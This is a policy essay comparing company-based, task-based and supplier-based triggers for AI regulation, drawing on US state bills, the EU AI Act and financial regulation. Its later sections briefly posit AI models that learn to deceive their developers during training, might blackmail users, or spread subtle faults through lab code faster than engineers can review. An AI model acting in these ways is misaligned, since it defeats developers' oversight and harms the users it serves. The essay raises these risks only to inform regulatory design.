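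The state definitions would still matter if Congress passed one of the three newer proposals, because none of them overrides stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects mainly to how little it would let the government do. He calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. He is criticizing what the duties require rather than what triggers them. A company may be willing to be named as a regulated firm if the duties are light.

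### Duties for companies on a list

The most extreme form of this approach is to deal with particular companies, as the White House has done. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

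With a list, nobody needs to count operations or examine accounts, and every company can tell whether the commitments apply to it. The government could also set deadlines within weeks, while most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would not apply for a year and a half.

But only companies that sign take on these commitments. A seventh company that trains an equally powerful model next spring would not be covered until somebody asked it to join. A list of companies also becomes outdated. In July 2025, when Ball and Ramakrishnan published their proposal, few people would have put SpaceX among the leading AI developers. A spending test would have covered such a newcomer automatically once it spent enough.

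The list also does not show what the companies' systems do. The same commitments apply whether a signatory's model writes advertisements or helps run a power grid.

### Splitting the company to stay below the line

An obvious way to evade a company-based law is to divide the company. A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year on research could split that budget equally between two subsidiaries, keeping each below a $1 billion threshold.

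Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners. In bankruptcy, a judge may combine the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat several firms as a single employer, and banking law has tests for whether one company controls another. They add that so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that a sudden reorganisation would be easy to spot.

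The state laws already use this solution for revenue by including the revenue of a developer's affiliates. An affiliate is any person who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. Google could not avoid these duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary, because Google's revenue would still count.

AGORA's text of SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but not their compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company then improves it with another 5 × 10^25, the model has received 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has passed the 10^26 threshold. A lawyer reading the text literally could argue that neither is a frontier developer, though a court might well reject that argument. The argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, because their definition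 of a "person" includes a group acting together.

Common-control rules are weaker when the companies really are separate. A technology giant might own a minority of a start-up, rent it computing power and sell the start-up's models without clearly controlling it. Whether the giant's revenue counts would then depend on their contracts. The ownership filings in New York and Illinois should help, since private companies must name everyone who owns at least 5%, but a list of shareholders does not establish who controls the company. Still, the reply to the evasion objection is convincing for the few companies these laws are meant for.

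### What happens when dangerous capabilities spread

The other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a law covering only the largest developers would miss a much smaller company whose model might one day help someone build a biological weapon. Cheaper training and freely downloadable models make this more likely.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies may then be insufficient. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would keep producing risks of their own, such as skilled deception during training, and society would need to learn about these first from frontier companies. This is a good reason to keep the law, but it doesn't address the smaller company.

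They consider some ways of dealing with developers behind the frontier. A separate company-based law could cover these firms if only a manageable number of them had a dangerous kind of model, but the number would probably not stay manageable for long. Governments could also restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They concede that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate these remaining risks.

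California's legislators acknowledged the same problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. Starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology will review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature. But the department's task is to keep the definition of "frontier model" at the frontier and limit "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. If the frontier moves up, a review that did this would tend to raise the thresholds and exclude more of the models behind it. Legislators also removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, so only a new statute can change it.

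For such a world, Ball and Ramakrishnan most firmly support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using frontier models for defence. Much of that work would fall to water companies, hospitals and grid operators, few of which will ever train a frontier model or spend $1 billion a year on AI research. A law requiring that work would have to apply to them because of the infrastructure they run.

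## Duties that depend on the task the system performs

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to a small water company that uses AI to watch for dangerous pressure in its pipes, because the Act lists that task. They will apply regardless of who built the model or how little computing went into it. A statute that assigns duties by task needs a list of tasks, a test of how much a system must influence the outcome, and a rule for who carries the duty, and the list has proved the easiest of the three to write.

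### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The list, Annex III of the Act, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Each entry describes a system's intended use. The employment entry includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The entry on essential services includes deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

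The provider of a listed system must manage its risks, check its training data, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Deployers have fewer duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. But public bodies must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, as must private companies that provide public services, such as a contractor that screens benefit claims.

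AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval, such as a lift. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, redefined "safety component". Software now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

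If a dam supplies water or electricity, its floodgate controller would probably count as a safety component even if the operator bought it to save money, because a fault could drown people. The operator could argue that it doesn't count, because the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as ones that the infrastructure can run without, and a dam can't run without its main controller.

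### The exception for minor and preparatory tasks

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk and the system meets one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. For a narrow procedural task, the law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.

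The provider makes this judgement itself. It must record its reasons before releasing the system and register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the database entry but kept the requirement to register, so officials can at least see who has claimed the exception and ask for the reasons.

The exception does not apply to systems that profile people. For instance, a system that automatically evaluates a person's performance or reliability is always high-risk if its use is on the list. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that this makes the exception unavailable for a large share of the tools used in recruitment and staff management.

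The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, narrow the exception further. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains, a system can't use the exception if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Otherwise a vendor could qualify by splitting a hiring product into small "procedural" tools. Putting a human in charge of the final decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, points out that the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight also removed a system from the category, any system that met this requirement would stop being classified as high-risk.

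### Taking on the provider's duties by changing the purpose

Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 25 covers cases that the compute rule for modified models misses. The hospital software firm's fine-tuning fell far below the compute threshold, but the firm would still become the provider of a high-risk system if it turned a general chatbot into a tool for sorting emergency patients. This would be true even if it had done no training and had only written new instructions for the chatbot.

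The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but under the 2026 amendments it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can be fined if it refuses. This is sensible because developers know about weaknesses in a model that the firms adapting it often do not.

The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A developer could presumably do this with one line in its terms of service. The hospital software firm would then have to rely on a separate rule, under which suppliers of AI components agree in writing what help they will give. But a developer that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

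None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Vendors with private customers therefore have a good reason to release hiring tools before 2 December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterward.

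### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It was the first broad state law of its kind, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge then suspended enforcement. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

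The new law still applies based on what a system does, but its duties are much lighter. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining duties are mostly about transparency. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the tool played. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

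The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists seven domains: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services. It applies regardless of the company's size. The tool must "materially influence" a decision about a person, meaning that its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law does not cover advertising, routine scheduling, or summaries that contain no score or recommendation.

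Some exemptions depend on the organisation rather than the task. Health care is on the list of covered tasks, but most Colorado hospitals need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, because they are covered by federal health privacy law. They have further duties when a tool affects employment or a patient's eligibility for financial assistance. Insurers that already follow a separate state rule on algorithms count as compliant.

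If a covered tool leads to unlawful discrimination, the law also requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to their part in it. The law voids contract terms that shift one side's share to the other, and it holds a developer liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. American courts are already facing the question of how to divide blame between vendor and employer in a lawsuit against the hiring-software company Workday.

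The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on the draft for 26 October. The meaning of "materially influence" was one of the main points on which the department sought comments, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*.

### What counts as a decision

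Texas's HB 1709, which lawmakers considered until March 2025, shows why it is so hard to draft a definition of the tasks that trigger these duties. The bill would have covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to, or terms for, anything in thirteen categories, from parole and housing to voting.

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm picks who sees the advert, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. So the algorithm has arguably made a decision that affects their access to employment, and the business might have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for its use of social media. An employer that used a language model to help draft the job description could conceivably face the same requirements.

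The bill's wording makes this example weaker than it looks. The bill, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, exempted small businesses. It also defined a substantial factor as one that is both likely to alter the outcome and "weighed more heavily than any other factor". If the decision is whom to hire, the advertising algorithm is far from the weightiest factor.

But if the decision is who sees the vacancy, the algorithm may be the only factor. The bill did not settle which of these was the decision, so a large retailer placing the same advert would not have known which one counted. A strict test of influence can't resolve this, because a court has to identify the decision before it can weigh the factors. The bill also defined "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, so it may not have protected job applicants, even though employment was on its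 list.

### One hiring tool under four wordings

Critics of Colorado's test want a narrower one. The trade association CCIA (2026) prefers California's rules on automated decisions, which cover only tools that "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. The table applies that wording and three others to the steps of one hiring process in which a recruiter makes the final choice. The last column follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's broad reading of HB 1709 and ignores the problem with the word "consumer".

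| Step | California | Colorado from 2027 | EU, under the draft guidelines | HB 1709, read broadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model drafts the job description | No | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| A platform chooses who sees the advert | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software turns CVs into database entries | No | No | Not if genuinely separate | Possibly |
| Software scores and ranks the applicants | Only if it in effect replaces the recruiter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
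| Software summarises CVs without scoring them | No | No | Unclear | Possibly |
| Software books the interviews | No | No | Probably not | Unlikely |

The surviving laws differ most sharply on job advertising. Colorado's legislators excluded it by name, while the Commission presumes that targeted job adverts are high-risk, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns American employers.

The narrow wording has a serious flaw at the ranking step, which matters most to applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software ranks them, and the recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. She makes the decision about those 20, but nobody looks at the other 980. The employer could still say that a person always decides, and officials would have to know how many applications she opened to see that the software had replaced her for most applicants.

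Colorado's wording avoids that argument because ranking candidates is enough for a system to be covered. But it is less clear when a factor becomes "more than trivial". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the draft rules could cover a broad range of ordinary business activity. The exclusions for scheduling, advertising and summaries address much of this objection. On balance, a broad test with named exclusions seems better than a narrow test that depends on how much thought the recruiter gave the decision.

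### The case for regulating the task

The main advantage of a function-based trigger is that it covers systems nobody would call frontier AI. Suppose a three-person company downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and sells it to landlords for screening tenants. The company would fall far below any compute or revenue threshold. But from January, Colorado will treat it as a developer and the landlords as deployers, because housing is one of the areas its law covers.

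Basing duties on the task also ties them to the harm. When software rejects a tenant, Colorado's law requires the landlord to explain why. The tenant would want that explanation regardless of what the model cost to train, and even if its developer's new training method had made last year's compute threshold useless.

Defining duties by task also treats equal risks more equally. Colorado's legislators dropped "artificial intelligence" as the law's subject and covered any technology that processes personal data to produce an output, such as a score or ranking, that somebody uses to help decide something about a person. The law therefore covers an old statistical formula as well as a language model. It excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, so a landlord who uses a crude points table in a spreadsheet isn't covered. HB 1709 would have left a bigger gap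 because it defined AI as models trained on data, which excluded formulas written by hand.

Even Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this approach can address some risks from frontier AI. A rule about trading, for example, could address some of the risk from a developer's in-house trading model, and it would apply to everyone else who traded the same way.

So far, task-based duties address physical safety mostly in Europe. Colorado's law covers only domains that involve decisions about individuals, so it doesn't protect people living below a dam if an AI system controlling the dam fails. HB 1709 exempted software that controls physical equipment unless the software made a consequential decision.

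### Uses that nobody foresaw

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can list the important uses of a general-purpose system in advance. Future models may make possible new kinds of scientific, commercial or military activity, and most legislators are generalists with little time for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that any rule about the right way to use a technology turns current habits into law and may outlaw something better.

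They are probably right about new activities. But most entries on these lists are old activities, such as hiring and lending, and the law immediately covers a new way of hiring. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III without new legislation, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. But it can only add them within the existing eight areas, so a dangerous activity outside those areas would have to wait for an amendment to the Act.

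Task-based duties are harder to apply to general-purpose systems because their developers can disclaim the listed uses. Colorado's definition leaves out chatbots that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions, if an acceptable use policy forbids such use. If an employer pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot anyway and asks for the best ten, the employer is probably the only party with duties in Colorado. In the EU, it may become the provider under Article 25, with the full set of duties for a system it did not build and can't inspect.

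### Costs for small deployers

The objection that has done the most political damage is that these duties demand too much of ordinary companies. HB 1709 would have made deployers assess each high-risk system every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan think they would have had to answer technical questions that expert researchers struggle with, and that some would have given up on AI while others left every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people experiment with it.

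Legislators have tried several remedies. HB 1709's exemption for small businesses was the simplest, but it sacrifices one of the main reasons for basing duties on the system's task. The EU still covers small firms but lets them use simplified forms. Colorado's approach seems the most promising because it requires whoever can answer the technical questions to do so. The developer must supply the tool's known limits, the categories of training data and instructions for human review. The landlord then gives a rejected tenant whatever information the developer has provided.

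Basing duties on developers would still affect deployers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a federal draft that does not directly cover most deployers, but reports a law firm's view that compliance costs could reach them through vendor contracts.

Still, task-based laws have a poor political record. Colorado repealed its first law before it took effect, the EU postponed its rules by at least a year, and Texas legislators moved on to another bill, HB 149. The version of HB 149 that the Texas Legislature first published banned people from intentionally developing or deploying AI for purposes such as encouraging self-harm or crime, so it depended on a person's intention rather than the system's task. Since none of the three original schemes has ever applied, the costs and benefits that both sides quote are predictions.

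Duties that depend on the task can also be harder to enforce because they apply to so many organizations. A regulator of five or ten frontier developers could get to know them all, but Colorado's law will cover employers, landlords and lenders across the state, and only the attorney general can enforce it. For the law's first budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed that it would need four-tenths of one extra employee.

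### Dangers that arise in training

A model might learn to deceive its developers during training, before anyone has used it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about use are badly suited to such dangers. Users generally can't detect or correct a hidden tendency like this, and they may be its victims. It makes little sense to give users the safety duties for a system that might blackmail them.

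A law about tasks can also hold the developer responsible to some extent. The EU's 2026 amendments ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban is set to apply from 2 December 2026. A provider that never intended this use still breaks the rule if the system's training or design makes such images a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.

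But the provider's duty begins when it releases the system, so it does not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. Legislators have often intended this. The AI Act does not apply to research and development before release, and HB 1709 barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties over systems that had not yet reached customers. The objection therefore applies to all the lists described so far.

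### AI research as a regulated task

An obvious reply is to add AI research to the list. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own sample statute nearly does this. Without its $1 billion spending figure, the statute would have a function-based trigger, and its duties would apply to anyone doing research aimed at models with broad, human-like abilities.

A rule for everyone who carries out a given activity would also cover university groups and start-ups with modest budgets, so legislators would soon want some threshold back. Regulating tasks therefore differs less from regulating companies than participants in the debate suggest. When only a few companies can afford an activity, such a rule covers nearly the same group as a rule for those companies.

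"Automating AI research" is a more specific task and arguably a more worrying one, since the system is helping to build its successor. Defining it raises the same problem as the recruiter example. In a laboratory where models write most of the code and people choose the experiments, nearly all the work would count under a test like Colorado's, because the models' output is far more than a trivial factor. A test like California's would clearly cover only a process in which the system chose the experiments, ran them and trained the next model by itself. That test targets the danger more closely, but the laboratory could avoid the duty by having a researcher give cursory approval every hour. A better test might measure something harder to fake, such as the share of large experiments that start before anyone has read the plan.

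A task-based rule of this sort would have some advantages over a company-based one. A laboratory could not avoid it by splitting into subsidiaries, and it would cover a contractor that ran the research for someone else. A law can also impose duties that go beyond the research itself, such as requiring any company that automates AI research to vet its staff or guard its methods.

Officials would find the task much harder to observe, though. A rejected job applicant knows about the rejection and can complain, but nobody outside a laboratory sees a training run. Enforcing the rule would therefore require inspectors with regular access to the company, much like the government evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want to place inside developers.

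## What financial regulation learned about entities, activities and critical suppliers

Financial regulators have argued for years about whether to write rules for companies or for activities, and they have tried both. More recently, European and British authorities have added a third method, which is to name outside suppliers that many financial firms depend on and supervise those suppliers directly.

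### One activity or the whole balance sheet

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a paper that distinguishes the two older methods by what regulators consider when they set a rule (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev 2022, *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*). An activity-based rule limits one activity regardless of what else the company does, while an entity-based rule limits a combination of activities inside one company.

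A loan-to-value cap on mortgages is activity-based. If nobody may lend more than 80% of a home's value, the buyer of a $500,000 house can borrow at most $400,000, whatever other business the lender does.

A bank's capital ratio is entity-based. It compares the shareholders' money in the bank with all of the bank's loans, after weighting each loan for risk. Suppose a small bank needs capital worth 8% of its weighted loans, and that mortgages count at half their value and business loans in full:

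- Mortgages: $100 million × 50% = $50 million.
- Business loans: $100 million × 100% = $100 million.
- Capital required: 8% × $150 million = $12 million.

If the bank has exactly $12 million in capital, it can't add the $400,000 mortgage, even though the loan meets the cap. The loan would raise the weighted total by $200,000 and the capital requirement by $16,000. Another bank with capital to spare could make the same loan.

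These definitions cover the substance of a rule but don't specify what triggers it. Borio and colleagues point out that mortgage caps may in practice apply only to certain lenders, notably banks. Such a cap is still activity-based in their sense, but its trigger is the type of company, so a borrower who wants a 95% loan can look for a non-bank lender. A cap with a function-based trigger would apply to banks and non-bank lenders.

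Officials also mislabel their own rules. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, calls its approach to investment funds activity-based. Borio and colleagues find that key rules for those funds are largely entity-based, because regulators base them on a fund's whole balance sheet.

### When activity rules are enough

Borio and colleagues prefer activity-based rules when an activity can fail and cause a crisis even if the companies performing it do not fail, and regulators can make the activity safe without restricting anything else those companies do. Card payments are a plausible example. Bad software could stop them for two days while the operator remained solvent, and a standard for payment software would not have to cover the operator's other business.

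Banking as a whole fails the second condition. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and makes loans that borrowers repay over decades. Each activity is ordinary by itself, but doing both with little capital is dangerous, so a rule has to cover the combination.

The two kinds of rule also work well together, in what Borio and colleagues call a "belt-and-braces approach". The mortgage cap makes each mortgage less likely to lose money, and the capital rule helps the bank absorb losses that happen anyway, including losses on loans unrelated to housing.

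Borio and colleagues argue that a rule meant to protect the whole financial system should be stricter for companies whose failure would do more damage. Many people instead expect activity rules to treat competitors equally, and regulators often repeat the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". For example, regulators might give a company that handles 60% of a country's card payments two hours to recover from an outage, and a company that handles 1% a full day. This rule is activity-based because it concerns only payments, but it puts the larger company at a disadvantage. Borio and colleagues also want anyone who uses the slogan to say whether "risk" means the failure of a company or of an activity.

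If one vendor's software ranks applicants for 40% of a country's vacancies, a single mistake could shut the same person out of thousands of jobs. A legislature writing a function-based AI law could reasonably require more of that vendor than of a rival with two customers, even though both systems perform the same task.

### Four designations, and then none

US policy has shifted several times between regulating entities and regulating activities. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of the country's top financial regulators. The crisis had shown that companies without a banking licence, such as the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers, could endanger the wider financial system.

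Congress authorized FSOC to designate nonbank financial companies as systemically important, which puts them under the Federal Reserve's supervision. For risky activities, FSOC can only recommend that the responsible agency act. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz found in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019) that FSOC had used this power once, in 2012, when it proposed three possible reforms of money market funds. The securities regulator then adopted milder reforms of its own.

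FSOC designated AIG, Prudential Financial, GE Capital and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. By the end of 2018, none of the four was still designated. GE Capital shed its designation after selling much of its business, which is arguably what a designation should encourage. MetLife sued and won in 2016, partly because FSOC had not considered what the designation would cost the company.

In December 2019 FSOC voted to prioritize regulating activities over designating individual companies. It would also have to analyze whether the benefits of designating a company justified the costs before doing so, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). Under a new administration, FSOC removed both the priority for activities and the cost-benefit requirement in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023).

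The next administration proposed to reverse the change in March 2026. FSOC would largely restore its 2019 approach, under which it designates a company only if dealing with the activity is not enough, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). FSOC (2026) was still working on a final version in July. The US Treasury's account of the September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance.

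The 2023 reversal changed very little in practice. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that FSOC's committee on designations had not met once in the five years it reviewed, although the committee's charter requires quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that nobody had selected a company to consider. FSOC last designated a company, MetLife, in December 2014.

This is a warning for AI laws that rely on officials to name dangerous companies or models. A designation takes effort, the company may sue, and officials can keep putting it off. California's revenue test for large frontier developers is cruder, but it applies without officials having to designate anyone.

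### Why each approach needs the other

Kress and colleagues think the turn to regulating activities was a serious mistake. A company's danger to the financial system depends on how its activities and risk management interact, so a regulator who looks at one activity at a time may find nothing alarming. If the company collapses, it can hurt other firms by failing to pay what it owes them and by selling assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of similar assets they hold. Rules for the whole company can make a collapse less likely and limit the damage if one happens.

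But they don't think designation is enough either. A hundred small funds might all make the same bet without any of them being large enough to designate. Only a rule about the bet would cover them all. An activity rule also makes it harder to escape regulation by moving business to another type of company.

The case for starting with activities is stronger than this history suggests. Jonathan Gould, who regulates national banks and had worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private lawyer, argued in 2026 that officials should first deal with risks at their source, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. He also wanted them to ask whether bank-like rules would reduce the danger from a company that isn't a bank, which is a fair question about an insurer or an AI developer.

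Kress and colleagues' answer is mainly about American institutions. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can't write activity rules itself, and the agencies that can are divided by industry, with gaps between them. Kress and colleagues want a single regulator for financial stability before the United States relies on activity rules.

American AI policy has a similar problem. Different agencies regulate housing, medical devices, cars and power stations, and none of them is responsible for a model that works in all four fields. A federal law that based duties only on tasks would depend on each agency to notice the part of the problem that falls in its own field.

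### Suppliers that many firms depend on

Neither method deals well with a supplier that isn't a financial company. A cloud provider makes no loans and takes no deposits, but an outage at one provider could stop payments at dozens of banks. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a cloud failure in October 2025 affected many financial firms.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three European financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists the main criteria: the supplier's importance to the financial system, its part in essential financial activities, and whether customers have suitable alternatives. One authority then leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, carry out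 inspections and make recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances.

The authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services. Some of the listed companies are European subsidiaries, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators may still have limited control over the cloud providers.

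Britain has a similar scheme with a shorter test. Under Part XVIII of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many financial firms use them and of what type. It must also give the supplier a chance to object.

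In July 2026, the UK Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first critical third parties. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). UK regulators can make binding rules for these companies.

The British list includes very different companies. Form3, a payments technology company, is tiny compared with Microsoft, and a revenue threshold low enough to include both would also include thousands of other businesses. BlackRock is one of the world's largest investors, but regulators will oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. They are presumably interested in Aladdin, the investment software it sells to other institutions. Officials list companies by name, but they choose them for what they do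 for their customers, and the duties apply only to those services.

Designation also lets regulators spot risks that individual customers can't. Suppose ten banks use the same supplier, and each plans to switch to the same competitor in an emergency. Each plan looks sound by itself, but the competitor may have capacity for only two of the banks. Under both schemes, the new oversight supplements the banks' own responsibility for managing their suppliers.

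### No specialist AI developer on either list

By early December 2026 neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, but regulators listed them for their cloud services.

That may change in the EU. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said such developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining the scheme. Business Quarter reports no timetable. Companies might welcome designation because it could reassure banks and the duties are fairly light.

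Banks already depend on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found it in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to the firms. For now, regulators mostly address this through the banks. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes officials asking banks about AI agents, models built in China and plans for recovering from cyberattacks.

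A bank can give only partial answers about a model it didn't build. It may not even have a contract with the developer, since the model is often built into another company's software. The British law applies to anyone who "provides services" to financial firms. A developer that sells only to software vendors could argue that it doesn't, though the Treasury might reply that the service reaches the banks anyway.

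Critical suppliers are even harder to designate when models are openly downloadable. If 50 banks run the same free model on their own computers, they share its flaws, but there may be no supplier to designate, because the banks could keep running the model even if its developer went bankrupt.

### Suppliers to water companies, hospitals and power grids

The same test could work outside finance. For example, a small vendor might sell software that detects dangerous pressure in the pipes of 40 water companies. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules would already cover the product, but under a supplier test, regulators would also assess what would happen if all 40 companies lost the software at the same time.

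A government adapting the British test would need to consider how many operators rely on a supplier, how much harm would result if the service stopped, and how long the operators could manage without it. The last point matters more for water or hospitals than for many office systems. A hospital can cope with an outage much better if its staff still know how to work on paper for a day.

Supplier designation would miss a dam with its own custom-built controller. A fault could drown 60 people, but no other operator depends on the controller's supplier, so the supplier's failure would not threaten a wider system. The dam needs a rule about the task the controller performs, such as the EU's rule on safety components. Lawmakers would be wrong to treat supplier designation as a general safety law, because it is meant for cases where many operators depend on the same supplier.

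Financial regulators' oversight of critical suppliers is mainly about keeping services running. An AI system can stay online and give bad answers, or a developer can update a model overnight and change how 40 customers' systems behave. A regulator could perhaps call either a failure of the service, but tests of backup servers and recovery times would not detect it. An AI version of these schemes would therefore need notice of model changes and a way to return to the previous version.

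### What would count as leverage in an AI company

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks to justify regulating the whole company. One way to test that comparison is to ask what AI developers have that corresponds to leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets. If a firm buys $100 of assets with $5 of its own money, a 5% fall in their value wipes out that $5, while a firm that put in $20 would still have $15. Leverage turns a small loss into a collapse, and it is one of the main reasons Borio and colleagues think financial regulation needs entity-based rules.

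The nearest equivalent in an AI company may be how much work its models do compared with how much its staff can check. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a laboratory's code each week and engineers can properly review 800. A subtle fault in the agents could spread through security systems and new models before anyone noticed. Neither number is worrying alone, and a regulator would need to see the whole company to compare them. The analogy therefore supports an entity-based rule for a laboratory's internal research.

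The ratio would be less reliable than a capital ratio, though, because loans and capital are both measured in money, which auditors have long practice in counting. Code changes have no common unit, and one may fix a spelling mistake while another disables an alarm. The company could also manipulate the ratio by combining ten changes into one or letting engineers approve work after a glance. It could use a second model as a reviewer, but this helps less if both models share the same flaw.

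Capital also absorbs losses after the event, whatever their cause, which checking cannot do. An AI developer with $10 billion in reserve could compensate some victims, but it could not recover a stolen model or undo the release of an engineered virus.

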